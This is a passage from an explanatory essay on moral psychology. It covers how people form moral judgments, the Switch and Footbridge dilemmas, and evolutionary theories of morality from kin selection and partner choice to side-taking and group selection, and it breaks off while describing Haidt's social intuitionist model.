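# Morality as a biological adaptation: how people make moral judgments and whether reasoning can correct them

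## Moral judgment, intuition, reasoning and adaptation: the basic terms

Moral psychology is the study of how people tell right from wrong and how they act on it. One of its central subjects is moral judgment, a verdict that an act, a person or a practice is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy. People in every society judge one another this way, and someone judged badly may lose friends, reputation or liberty. Many researchers now hold that the capacity for moral judgment evolved and that it works mostly through quick intuition, with conscious reasoning playing a smaller role than philosophers used to give it. Others dispute one or the other of these claims.

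The word "morality" has two uses that are easy to confuse. *Morality* (Barrett, 2026), an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, distinguishes a normative use, for what actually is good or bad, from a descriptive use, for what people consider good or bad. Psychologists mostly use the word in the descriptive sense. When they report that most people condemn an act, they are not claiming that the act is wrong, which would require a further argument.

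### What counts as a moral judgment

There is no agreed definition of what counts as moral. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) defined moral judgments as evaluations of a person's actions or character against virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. On that definition, "He cheated his brother" is a moral judgment, but praise for a daring chef is not, because nobody has a duty to cook daringly. Haidt deliberately left the boundary loose, noting that people in some health-conscious circles look down morally on those who eat cheeseburgers. Barrett, writing 25 years later, still lists the boundary of morality as an unresolved question.

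Moral judgments also come in several kinds. Malle and Robbins, in *Modern Moral Psychology*, the introduction to a Cambridge handbook, describe good-or-bad evaluations as the simplest and fastest, followed by judgments of wrongness, with judgments of blame and character more complex because they build on the simpler ones. A witness who sees a driver hit a cyclist may recognise at once that something bad has happened, but blame depends on whether the driver was drunk, distracted or had no time to stop. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, adds that judgments of wrongness, blame, punishment and praise depend to different degrees on the person's intentions and the outcome of the act. An experimenter who asks "was it wrong?" may therefore get a different pattern of answers from one who asks "how much punishment does he deserve?", and the participants need not be inconsistent. Malle and Robbins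 also warn against inferring moral behaviour from moral judgment, since the processes behind condemning a theft differ from those behind refraining from one.

### Intuition and reasoning

A moral intuition is a moral judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious, step-by-step thinking that weighs reasons for or against a moral judgment. This distinction reflects a more general one between automatic and controlled mental processes. An automatic process runs quickly, without effort or intention, and only its result enters awareness. A controlled process is slow, effortful and voluntary, and it draws on limited attention. For most adults, recognising a familiar face is automatic and working out a tax return is controlled.

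Haidt counts intuition, reasoning and the appraisals contained in emotions as forms of cognition, since all of them take in information and yield some assessment of it, so the contrast between intuition and reasoning is not one between emotion and thought. How a judgment came about is also a separate question from how reliable it is, and an unconscious judgment can still be rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* points out that people do many simple calculations without conscious steps, and the answers are no less rational for that.

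The distinction is hard to apply because people can give reasons for almost any judgment if asked. A person may have reached the verdict by weighing those reasons, or may have reached it first and looked for reasons afterwards. Her explanation could be the same in both cases, so researchers cannot tell which happened by asking people why they judged as they did.

### Adaptations, by-products and cultural inventions

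An adaptation is a trait that exists because its effects helped ancestors survive and reproduce. A by-product exists because it comes with other evolved traits, not because selection favoured it. For example, blood's capacity to carry oxygen is an adaptation, while its red colour is a by-product of its chemistry. A cultural invention, such as writing, is something people devised and others learn from them. It depends on evolved brains, but people don't inherit it through genes.

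Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, tried to sort the social behaviour of animals along similar lines. He thought that posting sentinels to warn a herd was too remarkable to be an indirect result of other faculties. But he thought that cases like that of a blind pelican, whose companions had apparently fed it for a long time, were much too rare for a special instinct to have developed, which leaves something like general sympathy as the explanation. He admitted that it is often impossible to decide which kind of explanation is right.

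Moral judgment raises the same difficulty. Heyes (2023) describes scholars who believe that genetic evolution has specialised certain mental mechanisms for processing social rules, which would make at least part of the capacity for moral judgment an adaptation. The capacity could instead be a by-product of intelligence, sympathy and language, if selection favoured each of those for other reasons. A third explanation, cultural evolution, may account for particular rules. Barrett gives the example of religious dress, which some people regard as a moral duty and others as socially harmful, and reports that models of cultural evolution can produce norms that are arbitrary and vary between communities but still benefit the group. Each of the three explanations can be right about a different part of morality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers since about the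 start of this century have favoured explanations that combine biology and culture.

A trait's function is the reason it evolved, and its mechanism is how it works now. Darwin compared social feeling to hunger, which he thought animals first acquired because it induced them to eat. Getting animals to eat is hunger's function. Its mechanism is a sensation, and a hungry person thinks about food, not survival. Darwin argued that, in the same way, animals that would benefit from living together came to feel pleasure in company.

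Knowing why moral judgment evolved does not tell us what motivates it or how it works. Even if it evolved because it helped groups to cooperate, people may condemn cheats for some other reason, and they may do so by feeling or by calculation, since selection could have produced either mechanism. A quick and effortless judgment is also not necessarily an evolved one. Practised readers, for example, take in words automatically, although writing is far too recent for selection to have built a capacity for it.

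### Switch and Footbridge

Much of the evidence about how people make moral judgments comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced them into academic work in 1967, according to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, and used them as thought experiments. Psychologists later presented them to large numbers of people, and two versions appear especially often.

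In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track ahead. A man nearby can flip a switch that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the man stands next to a large person on a bridge over the track. If he pushes this person off, the trolley will hit and kill the person but slow down enough to spare the five. In both stories, one person dies if the man acts and five die if he does not.

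Most people accept the sacrifice in Switch, and far fewer accept it in Footbridge. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 website visitors for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). Averaged across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch and 51% in Footbridge, and acceptance was higher for Switch in all 42 countries. Since each participant answered both questions, at least 30% of participants in the average country must have accepted flipping the switch but refused the push. The ordering looks solid, but the percentages are less reliable because the participants were self-selected. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey about their background, 75% were men and 75% were younger than 32. Awad and colleagues note that the high figure for Footbridge may partly reflect who took part.

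The stories differ in two main ways. In Switch, the death is a side effect of saving the five, whereas in Footbridge the man uses the victim's body to save them. In Footbridge he must also push the victim with his own hands. The psychologist Joshua Greene reports that these two factors, harm as a means and what he calls personal force, strongly increase disapproval when both are present.

The answers take their labels from two families of moral theory in philosophy. Consequentialist theories judge an act by its outcomes. Utilitarianism, the best-known of them, tells people to bring about the greatest total well-being. Deontological theories hold that some acts are right or wrong because of duties, rights or prohibitions, whatever the outcome. A consequentialist judgment is one that is easiest to justify by an impartial comparison of costs and benefits, such as the verdict that the man should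 push. A deontological judgment is easiest to justify by rights, duties or prohibitions, such as the verdict that he must not. Both labels describe only the verdict, whatever mental process led to it. Someone who approves of the push may have carefully counted lives, or may just be less troubled by violence than most people.

### Four meanings of control

Whether people can control their moral judgments depends on what "control" means, and writers on the subject use the word in at least four senses. For example, a nurse might hear that a colleague has reported a friend for stealing medicines from the ward, and feel at once that the colleague did wrong.

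She may override the intuition on the spot. The report still feels disloyal to her, but she reasons that patients were at risk and concludes that it was justified. Haidt accepts that this happens but thinks it is rare, and likely mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. If the intuition is strong, he expects the person to state the reasoned judgment while the intuitive one persists unstated.

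She may choose when to reflect. She has not rejected her first reaction, but she decides to think before she speaks, perhaps by imagining the ward from a patient's bed. On Haidt's account, putting oneself in another person's place can bring up a new intuition that competes with the first. She may still keep her first reaction after reflecting.

She may also train her later intuitions. After she has spent some years caring for patients who went without their medicines, such a report may no longer seem disloyal to her. Her new judgment comes as automatically as the old one did, and whatever control she had lay in her earlier choice of what to practise or attend to. Darwin similarly wrote that habit greatly strengthens the social instincts, and with them obedience to the wishes of the community.

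Finally, someone else's argument may change the nurse's mind, as when a friend points out that the thief had ignored two private warnings. Haidt gives this route a larger role than solitary reasoning, although he thinks that moral arguments seldom persuade, and that when they do, it is by triggering new feelings in the listener rather than through logic. It is debatable whether such a change counts as the nurse controlling her own judgment, since another person started it.

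Evidence about one of these abilities reveals little about the others. For example, an experimenter who gives participants a few seconds to answer may learn something about overriding but nothing about training that takes years.

### From Darwin's moral sense to the turn to intuition

Darwin's book gave the debate its evolutionary starting point. He argued that any animal with well-marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed nearly as far as the human one. Social instincts make the animal enjoy company, feel some sympathy and help its fellows. A desire such as hunger fades once satisfied, but the social instinct is always present, so an animal that remembers giving way to the passing desire looks back with dissatisfaction. Language allows the community to express how each member ought to act, and habit strengthens the result. Darwin thought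 that such an animal's morality could differ from ours. If people grew up under the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". He also disagreed with John Stuart Mill, who believed that moral feelings are acquired and not innate, and with Alexander Bain, who believed that each individual acquires the moral sense during life. In a footnote reprinted in *Darwin against utilitarians* (2009), he called Bain's view "at least extremely improbable" on the general theory of evolution.

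A century later the leading figure in the psychology of morality was Lawrence Kohlberg. He presented boys and young men with moral dilemmas, the best known of which asks whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg studied the reasons they gave and arranged these in six stages, grouped into a preconventional level (reward and punishment), a conventional level (the rules of others) and a postconventional level (principles that people have reasoned out for themselves). He held that people ultimately decide by conscious reasoning. In 2001 Haidt argued that people usually judge by intuition and use reasoning to defend their judgments to others. Greene and his colleagues published an influential brain-imaging study of moral dilemmas in the same year. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene links deontological judgments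 to automatic emotional responses and consequentialist ones to controlled reasoning. Malle and Robbins call this shift toward intuition a revolution, but add that over the past decade several researchers have cast doubt on the evidence for it and found new evidence that reasoning matters.

### Where the accounts part

Researchers still disagree about how much of the capacity for moral judgment is inborn, and about whether natural selection favoured moral judgment itself or only the more general abilities it draws on. They also disagree about whether people reach moral judgments by reasoning or mostly use reasoning to defend judgments they have already made intuitively. Neither view settles how much control people have over their intuitions, since someone who doubts that people often override their intuitions on the spot can still believe that argument and practice change those intuitions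 over time.

The remaining dispute is philosophical. Suppose people feel a stronger duty to their own group than to strangers because that feeling helped their ancestors leave more offspring. Some philosophers think this history gives people a reason to distrust the feeling. Others reply that a belief can have an evolutionary cause and still be true, and that critics need to show why this cause would mislead people.

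## Evolutionary accounts of where moral judgment comes from

Moral judgment can put people at a disadvantage. Someone who condemns a thief may make an enemy, and someone who obeys a rule against stealing goes without things she could have taken. If the capacity for moral judgment is an adaptation, it must have brought our ancestors a benefit that outweighed these disadvantages, and researchers disagree about what that benefit was. The main candidates are cooperation with relatives and neighbours, a good reputation among potential partners, safety when other people fight, and the success of one's group. Some philosophers think moral judgment is a by-product of other traits or a cultural invention rather than an adaptation. These accounts imply different patterns in what people condemn, so those patterns are evidence about where moral judgment comes from.

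### Kin, favours and other forms of cooperation

Biologists explain much animal cooperation by kin selection, a theory that William Hamilton published in the 1960s. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because those relatives may carry copies of it. It spreads if the number of offspring the relative gains, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, is greater than the number the helper loses. Suppose that helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so helping a brother is worth 1.5 offspring to the helper and the gene spreads. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so the same help is worth only 0.375, which is less than the one offspring lost.

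Favours between unrelated people need another explanation. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that doing a favour can benefit the giver if the recipient later returns it. For example, two people might meet many times, and at each meeting either can give up 1 unit of benefit to give the other 3. If both help, each gains 2 overall. But in a single meeting, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

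Now suppose one of them plays tit-for-tat, which means helping at the first meeting and afterwards copying what the other did last time. Let *w* be the chance, after any meeting, that the two will meet again. A partner who always helps gains 2 now, 2*w* on average from the next meeting, 2*w*² from the one after that, and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − *w*). A partner who never helps gains 3 at the first meeting and nothing later. Always helping therefore gains more if 2/(1 − *w*) is greater than 3, which means *w* must be greater than 1/3. With an even chance of meeting again, the partner can expect 4 from always helping and 3 from never helping. If the chance is only 1/4, the expected gain from always helping falls to about 2.7, which is less than the 3 from never helping.

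Cheating once and then making amends has the same threshold. The cheat gains an extra 1 at the first meeting but ends up 3 worse off at the next, so cheating this way is worthwhile only if *w* is below 1/3. For any cost *c* and benefit *b*, the threshold is *c*/*b*, so favours whose benefit far exceeds their cost can survive even among people who seldom meet. The calculation shows only that reciprocity can last once it is common. In a population where nobody returns favours, the first tit-for-tat player loses 1 with every new partner and gets nothing back.

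If selection shaped moral judgment through kin selection and reciprocity, people should praise those who care for their families and return favours, and condemn those who do not. But these predictions leave out much of morality, including courage, obedience and respect for property. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) therefore extended the idea in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, calling their theory "morality-as-cooperation". They used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to identify seven kinds of cooperation: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession.

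Curry and colleagues include bravery and deference on that list because rivals for the same food or mate can both avoid injury if they display their strength and the weaker one gives way. On this view, admiration for heroes and respect for elders come from ways of settling conflicts without an all-out fight. Respect for possession works similarly, since rivals don't need to fight over something if the rule is that the first holder keeps it.

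The theory's central prediction is that every society will regard all seven cooperative behaviors as morally good wherever they arise, and their opposites, such as cowardice and theft, as bad. The ethnographic records of 60 societies supported this bold prediction almost without exception. Curry and colleagues allow, however, that people will condemn a cooperative act if it interferes with some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another to rob a bank. This is reasonable, since moral values do conflict, but it also lets the theory's defenders explain away a counterexample unless they say in advance which form of cooperation is the larger one.

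The psychologist Robert Kurzban raises a more basic objection in *The evolved functions of morality*. He accepts that kin selection explains why people help relatives and that the genetic harm from inbreeding explains why siblings avoid sex with each other. But that harm falls on the siblings and their children, so it does not explain why a stranger should call their behaviour wrong and want them punished. Curry and colleagues hold that the mechanisms that motivate cooperation also supply the criteria by which people judge and police others. Even if that is true, it does not explain how people benefited from judging others.

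### One moral faculty or several systems

*The Evolution of Moral Cognition* (Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby, 2019) argues that selection would have produced a number of specialised mental systems for cooperation, because behaviour that helped ancestors in one kind of relationship would have hurt them in another. Friends must return favours for the friendship to last, but close relatives need not. A group project fails unless someone punishes free riders, people who take the benefits without sharing the work, but two people who trade favours can do without punishment if each can find another partner.

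Cosmides and colleagues' most detailed example is food sharing. When success in foraging depends mostly on luck, a hunter who shares today is likely to need help next week, and a band is better off if all its members share widely. When success depends mostly on effort, wide sharing rewards the idle. They therefore expect the mind to contain "situation detectors" that respond to cues of luck or laziness and trigger different intuitions about who ought to share. The cues can be abstract, such as a run of failures too long to be bad luck. On this account, two people with the same evolved systems may disagree about helping the poor because one sees poverty as misfortune and the other sees it as a lack of effort.

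They conclude that there is probably no single faculty of moral cognition, and that no single principle, such as maximising happiness, is likely to fit all moral intuitions. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of morality*, emphasise what moral judgments have in common. Whether the offence is theft, incest or blasphemy, uninvolved people judge it, want punishment and claim to be impartial. When a society starts to see a habit such as smoking as immoral and not just unhealthy, the habit attracts the same outrage and censure as older offences. The two positions are compatible if specialised systems supply many of the rules and some shared mechanism handles condemnation. The difference in emphasis still matters to the search for a function, because a mechanism that works the same way for every offence may have a purpose unrelated to any of them.

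### Partner choice and fair bargaining

Tit-for-tat is a way of dealing with a partner one can't leave, but in many situations people can leave. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) base their account on this ability to leave, and apply it mainly to fairness. They distinguish partner control, in which a cooperator answers cheating with cheating, from partner choice, in which she goes to someone else. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, illustrates partner choice. It can eat the parasites on a larger fish, which benefits both, or cheat by eating the larger fish's mucus. Cheated clients don't need to punish the cleaner, because it loses their business when they swim off to another one.

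Whether people can choose their partners affects how they divide what they produce together. If two people can work only with each other and would otherwise get nothing, the weaker one does better to accept 1 unit out of 12 than to refuse. Almost any division can then be stable, and the more powerful partner is likely to decide it. If both can find other partners, anyone who gets less than she could earn with someone else will leave. People with equal opportunities outside the partnership should therefore end up with equal shares for equal contributions, even if one of them is stronger.

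The same reasoning covers unequal contributions. If one person puts three units of effort into a venture and her partner puts in one, Baumard and colleagues argue that she must receive three times as much. Otherwise she would do better to take the smaller role in three other ventures. A talented person can also expect more, because she makes any venture she joins productive and so has better alternatives. The strength of the account is that it uses competition for partners to explain divisions that look fair and that few people find strange.

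The Nash product, a formula from bargaining theory, makes the role of outside options precise. It multiplies the two parties' gains, where each party's gain is what it receives minus what it could get elsewhere. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that, under certain assumptions about rational bargaining, the parties should choose the division that maximizes this product. If they have 12 units to divide and neither has anything to fall back on, a 6–6 split gives 6 × 6 = 36, while 7–5 gives 35 and 8–4 gives 32, so they should divide equally.

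If one party can get 4 units elsewhere, a 6–6 split gains her only 2 over that alternative, and the product of their gains is 2 × 6 = 12. The product is 4 × 4 = 16 at 8–4 and 5 × 3 = 15 at 9–3, so the best split is 8–4. She gets the 4 units she could have had anyway, plus half of the remaining 8. If both could get 4 elsewhere, the best split would again be 6–6.

André (2022), in *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer*, connects the formula to evolution. He assumes that selection favoured people who looked like good cooperative partners to invest in. Such people must weigh what they can take from an interaction now against its effect on their reputation later. In his two-player model, this trade-off leads individuals to maximise a generalised Nash product, in which the two parties' gains can carry different weights. André still lists the full statement of the theory as a preprint, so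 it has received less scrutiny to date than the older work on partner choice.

The formula treats all outside options alike, but people may not. If the 4 units come from a skill that took years to learn, both parties may consider an 8–4 split fair. If they come from land that one party's grandfather seized, the other party may accept the split because she has to and still call it unjust. Defenders of the account therefore need to say which advantages people intuitively see as justifying a larger share, rather than just tolerate.

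Baumard and colleagues explain why competition for partners might have produced sincere moral motives rather than clever egoists who behave well only when someone may be watching. They imagine Bob, who respects others' interests when it suits him, and Ann, who values doing so for its own sake. Both have been reliable so far, but Ann is the better partner because she is less likely to cheat when a good opportunity comes up. Bob may hide his motives for years, but one mistake about whether anybody is looking can ruin his reputation, so caring about fairness may be the safest way to seem fair.

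This argument works only if people can detect one another's motives at least sometimes. Baumard and colleagues cite an experiment by Philip Tetlock and others in which participants judged a hospital administrator. Some read that he had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought best of him if he quickly chose the boy, and worst if he hesitated and then chose the money. Others read that he could save only one of two boys, and they preferred an administrator who took his time. In both cases, participants treated his speed as a clue to what he cared about.

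Partner choice should favour fairness and respect for others' rights more than a general wish to do good. Few people would want to hunt with someone who would sacrifice his companions for the benefit of the larger group, even if a utilitarian might approve. Baumard and colleagues grant that selection for good partners does not directly explain virtues such as purity or piety. Fitouchi, André and Baumard later tried to fill this gap in *Moral disciplining*. They argue that many societies condemn apparently harmless pleasures such as drink, gluttony and dancing because people see them as weakening the self-control that everyone needs to resist the temptation to cheat. This would link puritanical rules to cooperation, but almost any prohibition might be explained in the same way. The proposal could be tested by checking whether people who condemn drinking also expect drinkers to break their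 promises.

### Choosing sides in a dispute

DeScioli and Kurzban think that accounts based on cooperation have concentrated on conscience, which guides a person's own conduct, and neglected condemnation of others. *Mysteries of morality* describes moral conflict as a game between an actor, a victim and third parties who look on. They suggest that conscience may be partly a defence that steers people away from acts third parties would condemn. If so, condemnation came first, and its function needs explaining. They proposed a function in *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013), arguing that moral judgment helps bystanders choose sides.

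DeScioli (2016), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, asks the reader to imagine being alone on a desert island with a large man who demands their food. Telling him that theft is wrong is unlikely to help. But if fifty other people live on the island, the same words may bring dozens of defenders. The victim has an obvious reason to make the accusation, but it is much less obvious why anyone else should listen.

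Bystanders to a quarrel endanger one another when they take opposite sides. Suppose that ten people witness a quarrel and must each support one party, and that each suffers one unit of harm for every bystander on the opposite side. If they split evenly, everyone suffers 5 units. If nine agree and one dissents, the nine suffer 1 unit each and the dissenter suffers 9. If all ten agree, nobody is harmed. Each bystander is therefore better off on the same side as the rest, so they need a public signal that shows which side that will be.

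Bystanders could use strength as the signal for which side to take. If they all back the more powerful party, the fight ends quickly. But powerful people then learn that they can take what they like, which is bad for everyone weaker.

Bystanders may instead side with their friends, which protects valuable relationships and deters bullies. But because friendships are spread across a community, the two sides will often be about equal, and a small quarrel can turn into a long and damaging fight. Kurzban adds that people who can rely on their friends' support may be quicker to start trouble.

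The third method is to oppose whoever has broken a moral rule. If most people know the rule and what happened, they will agree on who broke it. Because they choose sides based on what someone did and not who they are, they support different people in different disputes, and nobody acquires permanent power. The drawback is that people sometimes have to abandon a friend or a relative. Kurzban gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose brother turned him in.

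This account allows moral judgment to coexist with the other two methods. According to DeScioli, the best method depends on which one others in the group are using, and communities settle some kinds of conflict by rank, some by alliance and some by moral rules. In *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment*, DeScioli and Kimbrough had groups of eight people play for real money. Conflicts broke out between pairs of players, and the player with more supporters won. The players quickly formed alliances and showed little sign of following the strong. The experiment supports the claim that people form alliances easily. It could not show whether moral rules work better, because players chose sides by ranking one another in advance and could not base their support on what a disputant had done.

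The hypothesis implies that a moral rule need not do anyone any good, as long as it brings bystanders onto the same side of a dispute. When a hungry man takes food from a hoarder, bystanders could condemn the man for stealing or the hoarder for refusing to share, and either rule would unite them if they all used it. A ban on lending at interest or on uncovered hair can serve this purpose as well as a ban on murder, so the hypothesis predicts that useless and even destructive rules will be common and that rules will vary between societies. It also predicts that people will argue a great deal about rules, since a new rule determines in advance who will win a whole class of disputes.

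Kurzban also argues that if punishment were meant to deter, its size would matter. For example, a fine of just over $20 would deter a thief who stands to gain $10 and has a 50% chance of being caught. But if people call for punishment mainly to show which side they are on, calling for torture works as well as calling for a rebuke. He mentions an Iranian woman who received 74 lashes for leaving her hair uncovered. Baumard and colleagues, by contrast, expect people to want punishments in proportion to the offence.

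DeScioli also uses judgments about Footbridge against accounts based on cooperation. He argues that a mechanism that evolved to benefit others should be sensitive to outcomes, yet people who reject the push do so even though it would save lives. One reply is that the rejection is a by-product of a rough rule for helping others, such as "do not kill". DeScioli answers with an experiment in which participants said they were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. If resistance to killing came from concern for the victim, participants should have been more reluctant to kill the brother.

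That is a good argument against the view that moral judgment evolved to produce the greatest benefit. It is less effective against partner choice, because people have reason to avoid a companion who would push them off a bridge to save five others. If any shared rule would do, it is also unclear why so many societies condemn theft and betrayal. Kurzban's answer is that cultural selection removes many destructive rules. The ban on interest, for instance, narrowed because it held back economic growth. This is plausible, but it concedes that cooperation matters too. Side-taking might explain why people have moral rules at all, while the benefits of cooperation explain which rules last.

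### Competition between groups

Darwin wrote instead that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another, and to sacrifice themselves for the common good, would defeat most other tribes. He thought moral qualities could spread in this way even if they brought the individual no advantage. If he was right, we would expect people to admire courage, loyalty and obedience, and to feel weaker duties towards outsiders. Darwin knew that many rules, such as some food taboos, seem to help nobody. DeScioli and Kurzban report that he attributed these to error.

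The standard objection, which Darwin himself saw, is that selection within the tribe favors selfishness. The bravest men go to the front and die in larger numbers, so they leave fewer children than the comrades they protect. A selfish member of a generous group benefits from its successes without making the sacrifices, so his descendants should gradually replace the rest.

Defenders reply that the outcome depends on how much groups differ. In one example, two groups have 100 people each, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. Everyone has 2 offspring, plus 4 more in the first group or 1 more in the second from the benefits of living among altruists. Each altruist has 1 fewer because they help others. In the first group, altruists therefore have 5 offspring each and the others 6, so the altruists' share falls from 80% to 77%. In the second, altruists have 2 each and the others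 3, so the altruists' share falls from 20% to 14%. But the first group produces 520 offspring and the second only 280. Altruists account for 440 of the 800, so their overall share rises from 50% to 55%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on special conditions. If both groups had started with 50 altruists, the altruists' share would have fallen in each group and overall. Even in the favourable case, their share keeps falling inside each group, and their overall share will eventually fall too unless selfish groups die out or new groups form in which altruists again live mostly with one another. These conditions are hard to meet because migration and marriage between groups tend to even out genetic differences. For this reason, many theorists since Darwin have preferred to explain altruism by kin selection and reciprocity.

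Culture may make the conditions for group selection easier to meet. Newcomers can adopt local customs, so neighbouring groups can differ greatly in norms while differing little in genes. In models by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, among others, groups whose members punish breaches of norms outcompete groups that do not, and punishment reduces the advantage of being selfish. Haidt is among the researchers who still appeal to selection between groups. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), he argued that it gave people, in addition to their selfish motives, a capacity to put the group first, which shows in team spirit and shared ritual. Such tendencies certainly exist, but they are weak evidence for group selection, because a reputation for loyalty also benefits the individual by making them an attractive partner and ally.

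### Morality as a by-product or an invention

All the accounts so far assume that selection favoured some part of moral judgment because of what it does. The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks the evidence does not support this. His *Is Morality Innate?* begins by separating good behaviour from moral judgment. Bees die defending their colonies, but nobody thinks they have a moral sense. In his view, a person has a moral attitude to an act only if she is disposed to feel guilt or shame when she does it and anger, contempt or disgust when someone else does. Showing that morality is innate therefore requires evidence of an evolved disposition to form such attitudes, not just evidence that people are naturally kind.

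Prinz gives two examples of abilities that did not evolve for their present use. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to play toy pianos, which they learned through a general ability to repeat whatever brings a reward. Fleas in a circus seem to play catch because the trainer coats a tiny ball with a chemical they dislike, so each flea that touches it flings it away. That reaction evolved to help fleas avoid noxious substances. Prinz argues that moral judgment combines general learning with evolved reactions that now also serve another purpose.

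Prinz grants for the sake of argument that sympathy, anger, respect and disgust are innate, and he thinks that people naturally enjoy company and find the distress of others unpleasant. He thinks people probably also have an innate tendency to avoid sex with close relatives, but he denies that any of these traits is a moral rule. People who dislike mouldy bread do not need a prohibition against eating it, and they do not blame a neighbour who eats some. To turn incest avoidance into a taboo, a community has to punish offenders and teach its members to feel ashamed. Prinz argues that an innate moral rule should make the taboo close to universal, but a survey he cites found a taboo against incest in the immediate family in only 44% of cultures.

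Prinz treats the prohibition of harm in the same way. Most societies forbid some kinds of harm and allow others, for example in war, punishment, sport or initiation. If the list of exceptions is open-ended, a universal rule against harm amounts to "avoid harm except where it is acceptable", which is true of any act. Prinz thinks people make rules against harm because a society cannot be stable without them and because people care about their friends. He suggests that a society that condemns a practice as impure has taught its members to see it as similar to things that disgust everyone, such as rotting meat.

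Prinz's argument about reciprocity relies partly on evolutionary theory. Some theorists argue that genes for generosity would die out because stingy people would exploit the generous, whereas a culture can teach nearly all its members to reciprocate. This is a fair point about unconditional generosity, but it does not rule out an inherited tendency to reciprocate conditionally. Tit-for-tat players stop helping those who cheat them, and they can compete with cheaters once they are common and meet often enough. Prinz's better evidence is that people's ideas of a fair offer vary between societies, apparently in line with how much each society depends on cooperation outside the family.

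The philosopher Edouard Machery makes a narrower claim. He accepts that people have an evolved capacity for norms in general, which leads them to readily learn what their community requires, feel bound by it and punish those who break its rules. But he regards the division of norms into moral ones and others, such as rules of etiquette, as a historical invention. In his view, some societies came to treat one class of norms as having special authority, and people who grow up in them learn to do the same. In a 2010 passage quoted by Curry and colleagues, he and Ron Mallon complained that researchers had not shown that every culture has norms that are moral in any rich sense.

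The ethnographic survey by Curry and colleagues only partly answers this complaint. It shows that people in many places regard cooperation as good. The coders counted words such as "duty" and "virtuous", and even a mention of "property rights", as signs of moral approval. That is a sensible way to find norms people care about, but it cannot establish whether they distinguish moral norms from other norms.

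Prinz's position depends on his view that moral judgments are based on emotions, which he assumes for most of his argument. Like Cosmides and colleagues, he doubts that there is a single moral faculty and traces moral judgment to several evolved systems. They disagree about what those systems evolved to do. Cosmides and colleagues argue that some evolved to work out who owes what to whom, so people should have intuitions about sharing and cheating that ordinary learning would not give them. Prinz thinks general learning and emotions with other uses should be enough to produce moral judgment.

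### What each account predicts

More than one of these accounts could be true. Baumard and colleagues say people may well have both altruistic and fairness-based dispositions. A rule that began as a way of choosing sides could also survive because it helps people cooperate. The accounts differ most clearly on harmful and useless rules, which only the side-taking hypothesis treats as normal products of the mechanism behind moral judgment.

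| Account | What people should condemn | Harmful or useless rules | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (kin selection, reciprocity and five other kinds) | Neglect of kin, cheating, disloyalty, cowardice, disrespect, unfair division and theft, in every society | Rare, or linked to some cooperative aim | A society that condemns one of the seven kinds of cooperation when no larger cooperation is at stake |
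| Partner choice | Taking more than one's contribution and alternatives justify; punishment out of proportion to the offence | Mostly rules that people believe protect self-control and trust | Intuitions about fair shares that ignore effort, talent and outside options |
| Side-taking | Whatever acts the local rules single out, regardless of their consequences | Common, because any shared rule can bring bystanders together | Bystanders who know the rule and the facts but still split according to friendship or rank |
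| Group-level selection | Selfishness, desertion and disloyalty to the group | Errors, which competition between groups should remove over time | Moral rules that regularly favour individuals at their group's expense |
| By-product or historical invention | Whatever a society has taught its members to feel guilt and anger about, or to class as moral | Expected wherever teaching attaches strong emotions to them | Moral intuitions that appear reliably in everyone and that general learning and non-moral emotions cannot explain |

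## Social intuitionism and its rationalist opponents

The evolutionary accounts do not explain how a person arrives at a particular verdict. Haidt argues that people judge mostly by intuition, and that moral reasoning mainly helps them to influence others. He expected this on evolutionary grounds, because people who judged only for accuracy would sometimes side with their enemies against their friends, with disastrous results.

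Rationalists think that reasoning, or at least sensitivity to reasons, regularly causes moral judgments. Most now accept that people often judge by intuition, so they and social intuitionists describe much the same mechanism but disagree about the role of reasoning in it.

### Six links

Haidt's social intuitionist model has six links, each a process by which one intuition, judgment or piece of reasoning affects another. He illustrates it with a friend who complains that someone called Robert has mistreated her. Suppose the friend is Anna, and Robert cancelled their holiday the day before, so she lost her deposit. She tells Beth, who is friends with both of them.

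The intuitive judgment link comes first. When Robert's message arrives, Anna immediately feels that he has treated her badly, without being aware of any reasoning. The post hoc reasoning link follows. She looks for support for her judgment and finds that Robert had promised, that he knew about the deposit and that he has let people down before. In Haidt's view, this search is one-sided and does not change her judgment.

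Anna then gives her reasons to Beth, which is the reasoned persuasion link. Haidt expects arguments to persuade by calling up new intuitions, so a description of Anna sitting beside her packed suitcase may sway Beth more than the point about promises. Beth may also be persuaded without hearing any reasons, because people tend to agree with those they like. Haidt calls this the social persuasion link, and he thinks it often changes what people privately believe as well as what they say.

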